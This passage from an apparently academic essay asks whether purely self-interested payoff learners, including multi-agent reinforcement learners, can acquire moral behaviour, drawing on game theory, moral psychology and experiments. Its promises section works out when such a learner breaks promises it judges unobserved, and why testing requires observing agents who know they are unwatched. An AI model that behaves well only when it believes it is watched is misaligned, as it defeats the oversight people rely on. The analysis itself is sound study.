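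Chiotis offers two arguments for caring for people who can't care for themselves. The first is that it is a form of insurance, since anyone may become old or disabled. The second is that it builds a reputation. Someone who doesn't take advantage of the weak is less likely to cheat an equal, so other cooperators will want to deal with her.

The insurance argument covers only misfortunes that could still happen to the person who helps. It does not cover being born with a disability or being an animal, because neither can happen to someone who is already an adult. The argument also requires that Laura's help today make others more likely to help her later. Chiotis expects this mainly in small groups that can identify and punish free-riders. A payoff learner has to receive a payoff before it can learn from it, and the payoff from this insurance may arrive decades later, when the learner is too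 frail to help anybody.

Reputation works faster. Suppose Laura loses 1 point by helping someone but gains 4 points in later dealings if a witness thinks well of her for it. On average, she gains by helping if someone sees her more than a quarter of the time. But what she learns depends on what witnesses admire. If they despise the person she is helping, her kindness may damage her reputation, and she will learn to withhold it. Such a learner could come to look after disabled children in one town and persecute them in another.

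Chiotis admits that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to explain why people first established conventions of caring for the weak. He takes the survival of these conventions as a sign that they serve a socially useful purpose. That is possible, but they could also have survived because many people already cared about those they helped, and a payoff learner has no such care.

### Promises that nobody checks

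The numbers in this example are invented. Breaking a promise gains the learner 1 point, but half of all breaches are watched, and a watched breach loses the learner 3 points. Keeping a promise earns 0. The table shows what the learner earns per promise under three policies.

| Policy | When watched | When unwatched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break every promise | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
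| Break only unwatched promises | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A learner that can't tell watched promises from unwatched ones can follow only the first two policies. It learns to keep every promise, including those it could have broken safely. A learner that can tell them apart learns to keep the watched promises and break the rest. The two learners have the same payoffs and learning method, and differ only in what they can perceive.

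This complicates testing for a moral disposition. The learner that can't tell the difference will leave an unguarded till alone, but only because it doesn't know the till is unguarded. To learn whether an agent has a moral constraint, one has to observe it when it knows that nobody will find out.

The learner doesn't need perfect judgement to start cheating. Suppose it notices a clue, such as a closed door, that correctly indicates whether anyone is watching with probability *a*. When the clue suggests that nobody is, the chance of being watched is 1 − *a*, so a breach earns an average of

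1 − 3(1 − *a*) = 3*a* − 2.

If the clue is right 60 per cent of the time, a breach earns −0.2 on average, and the learner still keeps its promise. If the clue is right 80 per cent of the time, a breach earns 0.4, and the learner breaks its promise. The threshold is two thirds. A penalty of 10 points would raise it to about 90 per cent, but no penalty will deter a learner that always knows when it can break a promise without being penalized.

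A payoff learner may become less honest as it gets better at judging others, because this skill could help it work out who will notice a broken promise. Gauthier wanted people to develop the same skill because it would protect cooperators from cheats.

In Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, a man finds a ring that makes him invisible, so he has no reason to fear punishment. Chiotis replies that nobody has such a ring in real life, and that everyone will eventually have to deal with someone more powerful. But a cheat doesn't need the ring if she can recognize when nobody is looking.

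### Helping whatever the other person does

In some moral traditions, people should help even those who have wronged them. A learner that meets people who take and give nothing back earns less by following this principle, so it tends to learn not to. If everyone cooperates, helping unconditionally earns the same as helping only those who help back, so the learner has no payoff-based reason to prefer either policy.

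A learner might stop checking on people and help everyone if there are no defectors and checking reduces its payoff. But unconditional cooperators allow defectors to return, as they did among Danielson's agents, and the learner will then get higher payoffs by checking again. Self-interest can therefore lead a learner to the principle of helping everyone, but will sustain it only as long as nobody takes advantage.

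### Reciprocity without a first partner

Returning help for help can bring a high payoff once enough others do it. To investigate how it could start, André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots searching for food in a small arena. Each robot's neural network had 182 connection strengths, which its offspring inherited with random mutations. Robots that collected more food had more offspring.

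Sometimes a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. It took an average of 2,000 time steps to free itself, but only 400 if its partner came close and stayed there. A partner that helped lost time it could have spent collecting food.

In their first experiment, André and Nolfi used robots with no memory. They ran ten populations of 100 robots with unrelated partners and ten in which each robot's partner was its clone, all for 500 generations. The clones evolved to stop foraging and go free each other. The unrelated robots avoided their partners, so they helped less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see them. A collision could leave a robot unable to get away.

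The researchers then gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded how often their partner had helped when they were stuck. This was enough information for a robot to help only those that had helped it. Reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations each.

One possible explanation was that the networks couldn't produce reciprocity, and another was that reciprocity wasn't advantageous. To test both, André and Nolfi artificially bred robots to reciprocate. For 1,500 generations, they gave robots more offspring for helping when the memory input was high and penalized them for helping when it was low. This produced an efficient Reciprocator, so the networks could produce reciprocity. They also bred a Selfish robot that almost never helped and a Helper that always did. The table shows the payoff of the robot in each row with each kind of partner.

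| | Selfish partner | Helper partner | Reciprocator partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| **Reciprocator** | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Two Reciprocators earn 173 each, while two Selfish robots earn 152 each. But a lone Reciprocator among Selfish robots earns only 147. If a share *f* of the population are Reciprocators and the rest are Selfish, a Reciprocator earns 147 + 26*f* on average and a Selfish robot earns 152 + 8*f*. Reciprocators do better once *f* exceeds about 0.28.

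Gauthier's lone convert faced a similar threshold, but she could become a constrained maximizer in one step, whereas the robots had to build up reciprocity through many small mutations. André and Nolfi bred another 62 reciprocating robots, this time also selecting for similarity to the Selfish robot. The closest still differed from it in 15 places in the network, and the average difference was 25.

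Robots that had only partly evolved reciprocity did badly. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat, some collided with it and couldn't separate, and others helped inefficiently. An imperfect trait can normally improve over the generations if each improvement brings some benefit. Improvements in reciprocity brought none until enough other robots already reciprocated, so the early versions died out before they could improve.

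Reciprocity became established only when the researchers added an average of one fully formed Reciprocator per generation. It then persisted in all 15 runs, and the robots helped each other fairly often. Two routes that were more natural failed. Populations that began with Helpers stopped helping before any of them learned to be selective. Populations in which half the encounters were between clones didn't develop reciprocity either, even after another 1,000 generations without relatives.

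André and Nolfi suggest another route, which they did not test. Some cooperation might begin as a by-product of self-interest, in a task where one partner's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. For example, when two people push a cart out of the mud, each has a reason to push harder when the other does, so responding to a partner's effort would benefit each of them from the beginning.

These robots evolved and did not learn during their lives, but a payoff learner can get stuck in much the same way. If its partner always defects, it never gets to respond to cooperation, so it cannot learn the right response from its payoffs. This is consistent with McAvoy and colleagues' finding that when two selfish learners both began by always defecting, they never stopped defecting.

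Weis and colleagues' learners avoided this trap by practising against random programs, some of which would have rewarded cooperation by chance. Self-interested learners can therefore learn reciprocity in some populations, but they need partners who already reward it. André and Nolfi likewise present their result as a general obstacle, not a proof that reciprocity can't evolve, since it has evolved in humans and some other species.

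### Wrong or merely costly?

Suppose Laura, as a child, loses 2 points whenever she hits another child, wears pyjamas to school or touches a hot stove. If she learns only from payoffs, she gives all three acts the same value. If her teachers then stop punishing hitting and pyjamas, she will learn that hitting people is as acceptable as wearing pyjamas. A larger penalty for hitting would teach her that it loses her more points, but not that it is wrong.

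Children seem to learn moral rules that don't rest on self-interest. Psychologists such as Elliot Turiel have reported that people in many cultures distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. People treat moral violations as more serious, explain the wrong by the harm done, and say the acts would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. On this account, a child who expects no punishment for hitting can still think it is wrong.

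The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued that children must have an innate capacity to make this distinction. *Is Morality Innate?* (Prinz, 2007) sets out her argument. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to make the distinction, even though their parents penalize both kinds of violation and don't explain the difference. Parents also raise children in very different ways, yet children everywhere seem to arrive at the same distinction. Linguists call this a *poverty of the stimulus* argument, because it infers an innate contribution from the gap between what children learn and the evidence available to them.

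In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) extends the comparison with language by proposing that people have tacit knowledge of moral rules, much as they do of grammar. His best-known evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts. Most people say it is acceptable to switch the trolley to a side track where it will kill one person, but not to push a man off a footbridge to stop it.

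Mikhail explains such judgements by two legal rules that people know even if they have never learned to state them. One forbids intentional battery, which is deliberate harmful contact with another person. The other is the principle of double effect, which can permit a harm that is a side effect of doing good while forbidding the same harm as a means. This difference seems particularly hard to learn from payoffs, because both acts kill one person and save five, and very few people have ever been rewarded or punished for either.

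In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail argues that critics underestimate how much children have to learn. He compares this knowledge to a legal code with abstract theories of crime, contract and responsibility for other people's acts, rather than to a list of commands such as "share your toys". In *Universal moral grammar*, he grants that none of the evidence for an innate moral faculty is conclusive, but thinks that together it gives the idea at least modest support.

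Nativists sometimes add an evolutionary explanation. The philosopher Richard Joyce proposed that natural selection disposed people to believe in moral obligations because a desire to help is unreliable by itself. A tired or distracted person may lose the desire but still believe that she has to help. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about Joyce's hypothesis.

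If the nativists are right, children have innate moral structure, so they don't begin as strict payoff learners. Even if the nativists are wrong, self-interest may not be enough, because the alternative kinds of learning may also depend on something that a payoff learner lacks.

### Learning from anger, words and examples

Prinz argues that children receive much better evidence than Dwyer supposed. Parents tend to respond to moral violations with force and talk of people's rights, and to conventional violations with reasoning and talk of social order. Other children may laugh at someone who comes to school in pyjamas, but they get angry at someone who starts fights. Prinz also doubts that the distinction between moral and conventional violations is as clean as Turiel thought. Taking the last biscuit without offering to share is wrong but not serious, and some religious people treat dietary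 laws as binding only because God commanded them.

On Prinz's account, moral rules develop from emotions that aren't themselves moral. Adults condition children to feel bad about certain acts, and the children come to blame themselves and others for those acts. A payoff learner could use the same evidence to predict which acts will make people angry. It would then divide the acts that lower its payoff into those that anger people and those that don't, but nothing in its payoffs would make it blame itself for an act that didn't lower them.

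Prinz's own evidence suggests that these emotions matter. Psychopaths often have normal intelligence, but their negative emotions are weak. In a study by the psychologist James Blair, they failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Prinz takes this as evidence against a separate moral faculty, since the deficit is emotional and affects much more than morality. The finding also suggests that ordinary rewards and punishments are not enough to teach this distinction to a learner without the usual emotions.

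Even careful observers can find it hard to tell whether someone is objecting to a wrong or reacting to unpleasant treatment. Around 1800, the French physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard tried to educate Victor, a boy who had apparently grown up alone in a forest. One day, after Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard scattered his books and dragged him towards the closet used for punishment. Victor usually accepted deserved punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard called this proof that the boy had a sense of justice. Prinz replies that earlier punishments might have taught Victor that sense, or that he might just have been upset to be attacked instead of praised as usual. Rats can also react violently to such reversals.

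*Learning about right and wrong* proposes that children learn the concept of wrong as they learn their native language, without anyone teaching it separately. A child who learns what "steal" means also learns that stealing is wrong, and acquires the appropriate feelings through a kind of conditioning. But a learner could use "steal" correctly, and know that people use it to condemn, while caring only about whether they will accuse her of stealing.

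### Inferring a rule from a few cases

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have argued that children can infer moral rules statistically, without an innate set of rules. Suppose a child starts out thinking that two rules about some kind of harm are equally likely. The narrow rule forbids causing the harm and covers four types of behaviour, while the broad rule forbids causing it or letting it happen and covers eight. If adults pick their examples at random from whatever the rule covers, each example of causing harm is twice as likely under the narrow rule. After three such examples and none of letting harm happen, the narrow rule is eight times (2 × 2 × 2) as likely as the broad one.

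This is a good answer to the claim that children have too little evidence. A few cases can support a fairly precise rule, including one that distinguishes between doing harm and allowing it. But the child must already be looking for rules and understand the difference between causing something and letting it happen. Stephen Stich and Chandra Sripada likewise propose a psychological mechanism that identifies the norms that people around the learner enforce through punishment, and infers their content. In both cases, the learner can learn the rule without being motivated to follow it. A clever maximizer could make the same inference to predict punishment, then break the rule whenever it expected to escape punishment.

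Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, try to explain both how children infer other people's values and how they come to adopt them. Their simplest agent cares only about its own welfare. A more social agent gives weight *γ* to the welfare of others and 1 − *γ* to its own. Suppose helping someone costs the agent 1 and benefits the other person by 3, and the agent makes no distinction between people. It values helping at

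−(1 − *γ*) + 3*γ* = 4*γ* − 1,

so it helps if *γ* is more than one quarter. The selfish agent has a *γ* of zero and never helps.

In the full model, an agent can give different weights to its own interests and those of its relatives, its group, people who cooperate with it, a wider cooperative community, and people in general. A child observes how adults trade off these interests and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the weights each adult gives them. She then moves her own weights towards those of the people she values, beginning with a caregiver. As she adopts the caregiver's values, she comes to value more people and learns from them too.

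A learner can also revise her principles to fit her attachments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, a white boy in Mark Twain's novel who becomes attached to Jim, a black man escaping slavery. This attachment conflicts with Huck's prejudices, so he changes his values to include Jim, and perhaps other black people. In the model, a learner can therefore extend concern to people who have no power over her.

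Everything depends on that first attachment. In simplified form, the child tries to reduce a penalty of

*v* × (her weight − the caregiver's weight)²,

where *v* is how much she values the caregiver. If the caregiver gives relatives a weight of 0.6 and the child gives them none, the penalty is 0.36*v*. A child who values her caregiver can remove it by adopting the same weight. For a child who values nobody else, *v* is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever weight she chooses, and she has no reason to change.

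Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core of morality, which children don't have to infer. They also say their learners depart from reward-based models. Their work shows how a child with a little concern for one person could develop a broad morality, but not how a purely selfish agent could develop one.

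### Trust before evidence

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks that children can learn ethics with the same general abilities they use to learn about objects, language and other minds. They observe people for thousands of hours, form expectations and correct their mistakes. This teaches them how a situation looks from someone else's point of view, what people intend and who is trustworthy. By three or four, children will question an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, which would be odd if they had learned only to avoid punishment.

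This offers an alternative to Mikhail's account of the trolley problem. Railton asked his students about a version in which the side track loops back towards the five people, and only the body of a man on the loop can stop the trolley. About 80 per cent still said one should divert the trolley, although the man's death would be a means of saving the five. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to beckon to a man, who will then step in front of it. Between 60 and 70 per cent said one shouldn't beckon, although nobody pushes him.

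The students also said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but mostly not for switching the trolley, even on the loop. Railton suggests that they were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. His classroom polls show how people might reach complex moral judgements from what they have learned about character, though the polls weren't controlled experiments.

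Railton assumes that such learning begins with curiosity and *default trust*, a readiness to rely on one's senses and other people before having evidence that they are reliable. An infant who waited for such evidence before trusting anyone would never have the experiences that provide it. Children are also cooperative by default. In their second year they will try to help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or a promised reward, and toddlers share what they have gained by working with someone.

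This helps with the problem the robots failed to solve, because somebody has to cooperate before anyone has gained from it. Designers could make a payoff learner start in a similar way by giving it a high initial estimate of the payoff from cooperation. It would cooperate at first, and might find a partner who cooperated in return. But a high estimate would not lead it to help when it expected nothing back. Railton also says that an artificial system could respond to others without sharing their feelings if it gave intrinsic weight to their goals, but a payoff learner gives those goals no such weight.

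As children gain experience, their trust becomes more selective. Selective trust helps a learner that values other people's goals avoid being exploited while continuing to help. A learner that begins with trust but cares only about its own payoff will instead use the same experience to keep cooperating with people who can reward it and stop helping those who can't.

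## What can external pressure teach?

A payoff learner stops helping people who can't reward it, but others can change its payoffs. Parents punish a child for hitting, neighbours stop lending tools to a man who never returns them, and customers leave bad reviews. Under such external pressure, the learner still learns only from its own payoffs, but those payoffs now depend on how it treats people.

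In the standard game, a modest penalty is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose somebody detects each defection with probability *c* and takes *F* points from the defector. Defecting still earns the learner 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the stranger does, but the penalty now takes away *cF* points on average. The slope of the learner's payoff changes from −1 to *cF* − 1, so cooperating earns more on average once *cF* exceeds 1. This requires detecting more than half of all defections if the penalty is 2 points, but one in four is enough if it is 5.

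Above that threshold, the learner drifts towards cooperating with everyone, including strangers who cheat it. It has a reason to cooperate conditionally only if the enforcers excuse defection against defectors.

If enforcers also wrongly penalize cooperators with probability *e*, the condition becomes (*c* − *e*)*F* > 1. With a penalty of 2 and a detection rate of 60 per cent, cooperation has the higher payoff if enforcers never penalize cooperators. If they penalize one cooperator in five, the left side falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and defection has the higher payoff.

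The condition assumes that somebody notices the defection, that somebody is willing to impose the penalty, and that the learner meets the penalty early enough to learn from it. A reasoner who knows the odds treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 points like an 80 per cent chance of losing 2.5, since the average loss is 2 points either way. But a payoff learner doesn't know the odds. If the penalty is rare, it has a 60 per cent chance of defecting 50 times without being penalized, and by then it may have almost stopped cooperating. If the penalty is frequent, it will probably be penalized the first time it defects.

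### A ruler who punishes

Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign. In the chapter of *Leviathan* that contains his reply to the Foole, he says covenants require a coercive power able to threaten a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking them. This is the same condition when detection is certain (*c* = 1), where any penalty above 1 point is enough. If a ruler's officers catch only one offender in ten, the penalty must be above 10 points.

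The sovereign doesn't have to be moral to enforce cooperation. Suppose he takes a quarter of everything his subjects earn. He collects 1 point when two cooperators earn 4 between them, but only 0.5 when two defectors earn 2. He therefore gains by enforcing cooperation as long as he spends less than half a point per game on it. The same reasoning would lead him to enforce any other rule that raised his revenue, even one that made his subjects poorer. Nobody punishes him for breaking his own promises, and he needs officers who won't take bribes.

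### Punishment by equals

People may be willing to punish each other without a ruler. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing one left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but gave the group 1.6 in total. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

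In half of the rounds, players then saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for the round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and up to 30 for ten. Three points were enough to make free-riding less profitable than contributing fully, because they reduced the free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, while a full contributor earned 32.

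Everybody knew there would be exactly ten rounds under each set of rules. Some groups stayed together throughout, while other players joined a new random group each round. Fehr and Gächter also shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that nobody could build up a personal reputation. If all the players had been payoff maximizers, nobody would have paid to punish in the last round, when there was nothing left to gain by it. They would have reasoned backward from that round and not punished in earlier rounds either, and nobody would have contributed anything in any round.

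Without punishment, 53 to 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round, and the rest contributed little. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round. Players punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard.

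This is strong evidence that peer punishment can change behaviour, even within ten rounds. It doesn't show that the contributors had become less selfish, because they could be punished after every contribution, including the last. The punishers did clearly act against self-interest, since they paid to penalize someone they might never meet again. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger, and compared it with the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought people who pushed in. One motorist was shot dead for pushing in, though nobody in the queue could have expected to profit from the killing.

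### Reputation

A bad reputation works like a delayed penalty. If Laura cheats Claudia and others find out, Laura loses points in later games with them. Claudia gives up only the time it takes to tell them. The same condition applies in the standard game, with *c* as the chance that others find out and *F* as what Laura loses from their distrust.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied reputation in a video game called Clean Up. Five players collect apples in an orchard, but the apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Any player can leave the orchard to clean the river, which benefits everyone. Players can also fine one another, losing 4 points themselves to take 40 from the target.

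McKee and colleagues recruited 120 people and paid them half a penny per point. Each group of five played seven rounds in which the players could tell one another apart and seven in which they looked nearly identical. Half the groups began with the anonymous rounds. People cleaned the river more when others could identify them, and their groups collected more apples. They also took turns cleaning instead of each looking after a stretch of river, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

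It's less clear why the players did this. They may have cared what the others thought of them, or they may have realized that an identifiable free-rider is easier to fine. McKee and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 120 artificial learners, but these were not payoff learners. Besides the reward for apples, each one received an internal reward of

−*α* × (the amount by which it cleaned less than average) − *β* × (the amount by which it cleaned more than average).

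Only one of the two terms can apply at a time. The researchers set *α* between 2.4 and 3.0 and *β* between 0.16 and 0.20, with an apple worth 1, so a learner was penalized about fifteen times as much for doing less than its share as for doing more. The model therefore shows how a concern for reputation can organize a group, but the designers built in that concern.

### Choosing whom to deal with

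Exclusion goes further than gossip, because people stop dealing with the offender altogether. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the British miners' strike of 1984, in which communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel. They also describe a model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which purely selfish players cooperate in all but the last round of a repeated dilemma when they can ostracize defectors.

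Payoff learners can discover this form of pressure themselves. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained populations of Q-learners that were rewarded only with their own payoffs. In each round, every learner saw what each of the others had done in its last game and picked a partner, who could not refuse. The pair then played a single game of prisoner's dilemma. A learner received 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated.

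With these payoffs, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current game, whatever the partner does. But a learner that has just defected may lose future partners, and each additional game of mutual cooperation is worth 3 points. Cooperating therefore earns more overall if it leads, on average, to more than a third of an additional such game.

When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the learners at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When the learners could choose partners, their behaviour went through several stages:

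1. At first they chose partners badly, so a record of cooperation attracted nobody, and almost all of them learned to defect.
2. From about 2,500 training episodes, they learned to pick partners who had cooperated and then cheated them.
3. From about 5,000, more of them learned to defect against partners who had just defected. Cheating became less rewarding, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.
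4. After about 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most learners played something like tit-for-tat.

These learners had no built-in concern for others. Each avoided defectors because it earned more with cooperators, and together these choices made defection a losing policy. With too little random exploration, the learners never reached the cooperative stage, even in twice as many episodes, while with too much they reached it sooner but cooperated less.

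They also had an accurate public record to consult and could always find someone else to play with. Exclusion is much weaker when people can't stop a cheat from using a shared benefit. Tax evaders, for example, can still use the roads.

### Paying others to cooperate

Pressure can also take the form of a reward. When Laura cooperates in the standard game, she loses 1 point and Claudia gains 2. If Claudia offers Laura a bonus of 1.5 points for cooperating and Laura accepts, each gains 0.5. Any bonus between 1 and 2 points benefits both of them.

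A payoff learner has trouble discovering this because the bonus takes effect slowly. Claudia loses 1.5 points immediately, but Laura's policy changes only after many updates, so under ordinary learning Claudia becomes less likely to give. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed a learner that avoids this problem. One network chooses its own actions, and another decides how much to reward other agents for theirs. After the other agents have learned from these rewards, the learner measures how their new behaviour affects its own payoff and adjusts the rewards accordingly.

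One test of the new method was a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one player must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary payoff learners ended up with negative totals because neither would pull the lever. Adding a simple "give reward" action helped in only some runs. Learners with the new method came close to the best possible total of 9, as one pulled the lever and the other rewarded it for doing so. In a small version of Clean Up, one learner specialized in cleaning the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

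Two of these learners also reached mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary payoff learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself. The bonus example shows why. If Claudia can pay and Laura can't, Claudia has a reason to pay Laura to cooperate, but no one pays Claudia to do the same. She defects and earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while Laura earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. They would still do better with a bonus of 1.1, which would leave Claudia with 1.9 and Laura with 1.1. But Claudia has learned only to pay Laura for letting her cheat.

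Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could use such payments to exploit others, and that they don't know how to prevent this. Their learners also had no way to refuse a payment. Weis and colleagues' extorters instead made their own cooperation depend on their partner's, but they too began by giving as little as they could in return for cooperation.

### Learning what the group punishes

In most of these studies, the designers or the rules of the game determine what counts as cooperating. A newcomer to a real society also has to find out which acts people punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built learners that find this out by watching when others punish. Whenever one learner had a chance to punish another, all of them saw the situation and whether the first punished the second. From these observations,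 each learner trained a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour.

One of their games is set in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits if they all plant the same one. Half the learners get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that a learner could spend eating. Learners take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot. They can punish each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

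In 20 runs, learners with the classifier settled on a shared colour more often than ordinary learners and earned more on average. They punished at least as much, but aimed their punishment at learners who planted the wrong colour or none, which taught the others what to plant.

In addition to the classifier, Vinitsky and colleagues gave each learner a built-in reward for punishing what it expected the group to punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. The classifier alone would not have been enough, because a payoff learner could use it to avoid being punished and leave the punishing to others.

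The norm was also hard to maintain. The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued in a second game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. The researchers suggest that once the learners stopped committing an offence, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as one, so the offence came back. Another possibility is that learners were still being hit at random after they began to cooperate, and the classifiers learned to recommend punishing cooperators.

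### Selfish learners among moral ones

A payoff learner in a mixed society meets others with different values, who put different kinds of pressure on it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) simulated this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, using populations of 16 Q-learners. These learners chose partners in much the same way as Anastassacos and colleagues' learners and played for the same payoffs. Some were selfish. The others learned from an *intrinsic moral reward*, a reward that designers add for the moral quality of an act, separate from the game's payoff.

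Four types of learner were prosocial, four were antisocial, and one was selfish. The antisocial types had the prosocial types' rewards reversed. Each population had eight learners of one type and one of each of the others. The table shows what the selfish and prosocial types gain from cooperating or defecting. For the norm-following type, which loses 5 points for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, the table's "cooperator" and "defector" refer to the partner's previous move.

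| Type | With a cooperator: cooperate / defect | With a defector: cooperate / defect | Better reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** (own payoff) | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Defect |
| **Utilitarian** (total payoff) | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 | Cooperate |
| **Kind** (5 for cooperating) | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | Cooperate |
| **Equality-seeking** (equal payoffs) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Defect |
| **Norm-following** | 0 / −5 | 0 / 0 | Either |

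Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, at about 70 per cent by the end of 30,000 episodes. But the selfish learner mostly defected in the kind population, and in the utilitarian one its cooperation rate fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. It kept cooperating at a much higher rate, close to 40 per cent, only when the majority sought equality.

The rewards in the table suggest an explanation. Utilitarian and kind learners do best by cooperating even with a defector, so a selfish learner can cheat them and lose little. Equality-seekers do best by matching their partner, which gives the selfish learner some reason to cooperate. But they can't teach it to cooperate fully, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and they themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. A selfish learner's cooperation seems to depend more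 on whether its neighbours respond to what it does than on how generous they are.

A norm-follower loses reward only by defecting against someone who has cooperated, so its safest partner is one who has just defected, because nothing it does to that partner can break the norm. In the population where they were the majority, norm-followers sought out aggressive partners, kept cooperating with them and let them take the gains. They earned the least in the game itself, while some antisocial types earned especially well. The norm covered only how they treated cooperators, so it gave them no reason to defend themselves or anyone else.

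Partner choice led Anastassacos and colleagues' purely selfish learners to cooperate, but the selfish learners in Tennant and colleagues' populations mostly defected, even when they made up half the population. This may be because some of the other agents welcomed defectors or cooperated with them anyway, so adding well-meaning agents can weaken the pressure on a selfish one to cooperate.

### Who pays for the punishment?

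In Fehr and Gächter's game, three contributors can each pay 1 token to punish and deter a free-rider. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps her token and still gets most of the benefit. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish defectors provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. A payoff learner in the contributor's position would learn to stop punishing, just as it learned to stop contributing.

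Something similar happened among the learners that chose their partners. When a tit-for-tat learner defected against a cheat, the others saw only that it had defected, and fewer of them picked it in the next round. Learners that always cooperated avoided this loss and for a time earned the most, even though cooperation depended on the tit-for-tat learners, which kept the cheats in check by retaliating.

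People could punish those who fail to punish, but whoever does so has to give something up too. Another solution is for people to punish cheats together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which cooperation can evolve if enough members of a group do this. Suppose that deterring a cheat takes 6 points and brings each member of the group 2. Nobody would do it alone, but if six people split the 6 points, each gives up 1 and gains 2. Each of them would still prefer that the other five do it without her, so the plan works only if everyone waits until enough others have committed.

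In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore a different hypothesis, that many people are disposed to punish those who break rules that benefit the group, even when this leaves the punishers worse off than other members. This hypothesis fits what Fehr and Gächter observed, and it also implies that the enforcers do not maximize their own payoff.

### Punishment can enforce almost anything

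The condition *cF* > 1 doesn't depend on what the rule is for. The 1 is what a person gains by breaking the rule, and that gain can be the same for a pointless or cruel rule. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain even a custom that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose that everyone in a village burns part of the harvest each year, losing 1 point, and that the villagers take 3 points from anyone who refuses to burn it or to help punish those who refuse. A villager who rebels loses 3 points instead of 1, so everyone obeys and the villagers rarely have to punish anyone.

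Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested peer punishment in a laboratory public goods game, changing only the usual return on contributions. In groups of four, each unit a player contributed returned 0.2 to each member, or 0.8 in total, so contributing left both the contributor and the group worse off. Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could punish, they contributed 3.4, and each player earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment. In a version where contributions neither created nor destroyed value, punishment raised them from 1.6 to 5.6.

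People who contributed more than the others in their group did most of the punishing, and they mostly said they did it for fairness or to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues then showed the wasteful game to new participants and paid them for guessing the moral rating that others would most often give each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best choice for everyone. Some participants saw records of earlier games with punishment, and those who saw more punishment rated contributing nothing more harshly. This suggests that people may treat punishment as evidence that an act is wrong, as well as a reason to avoid it.

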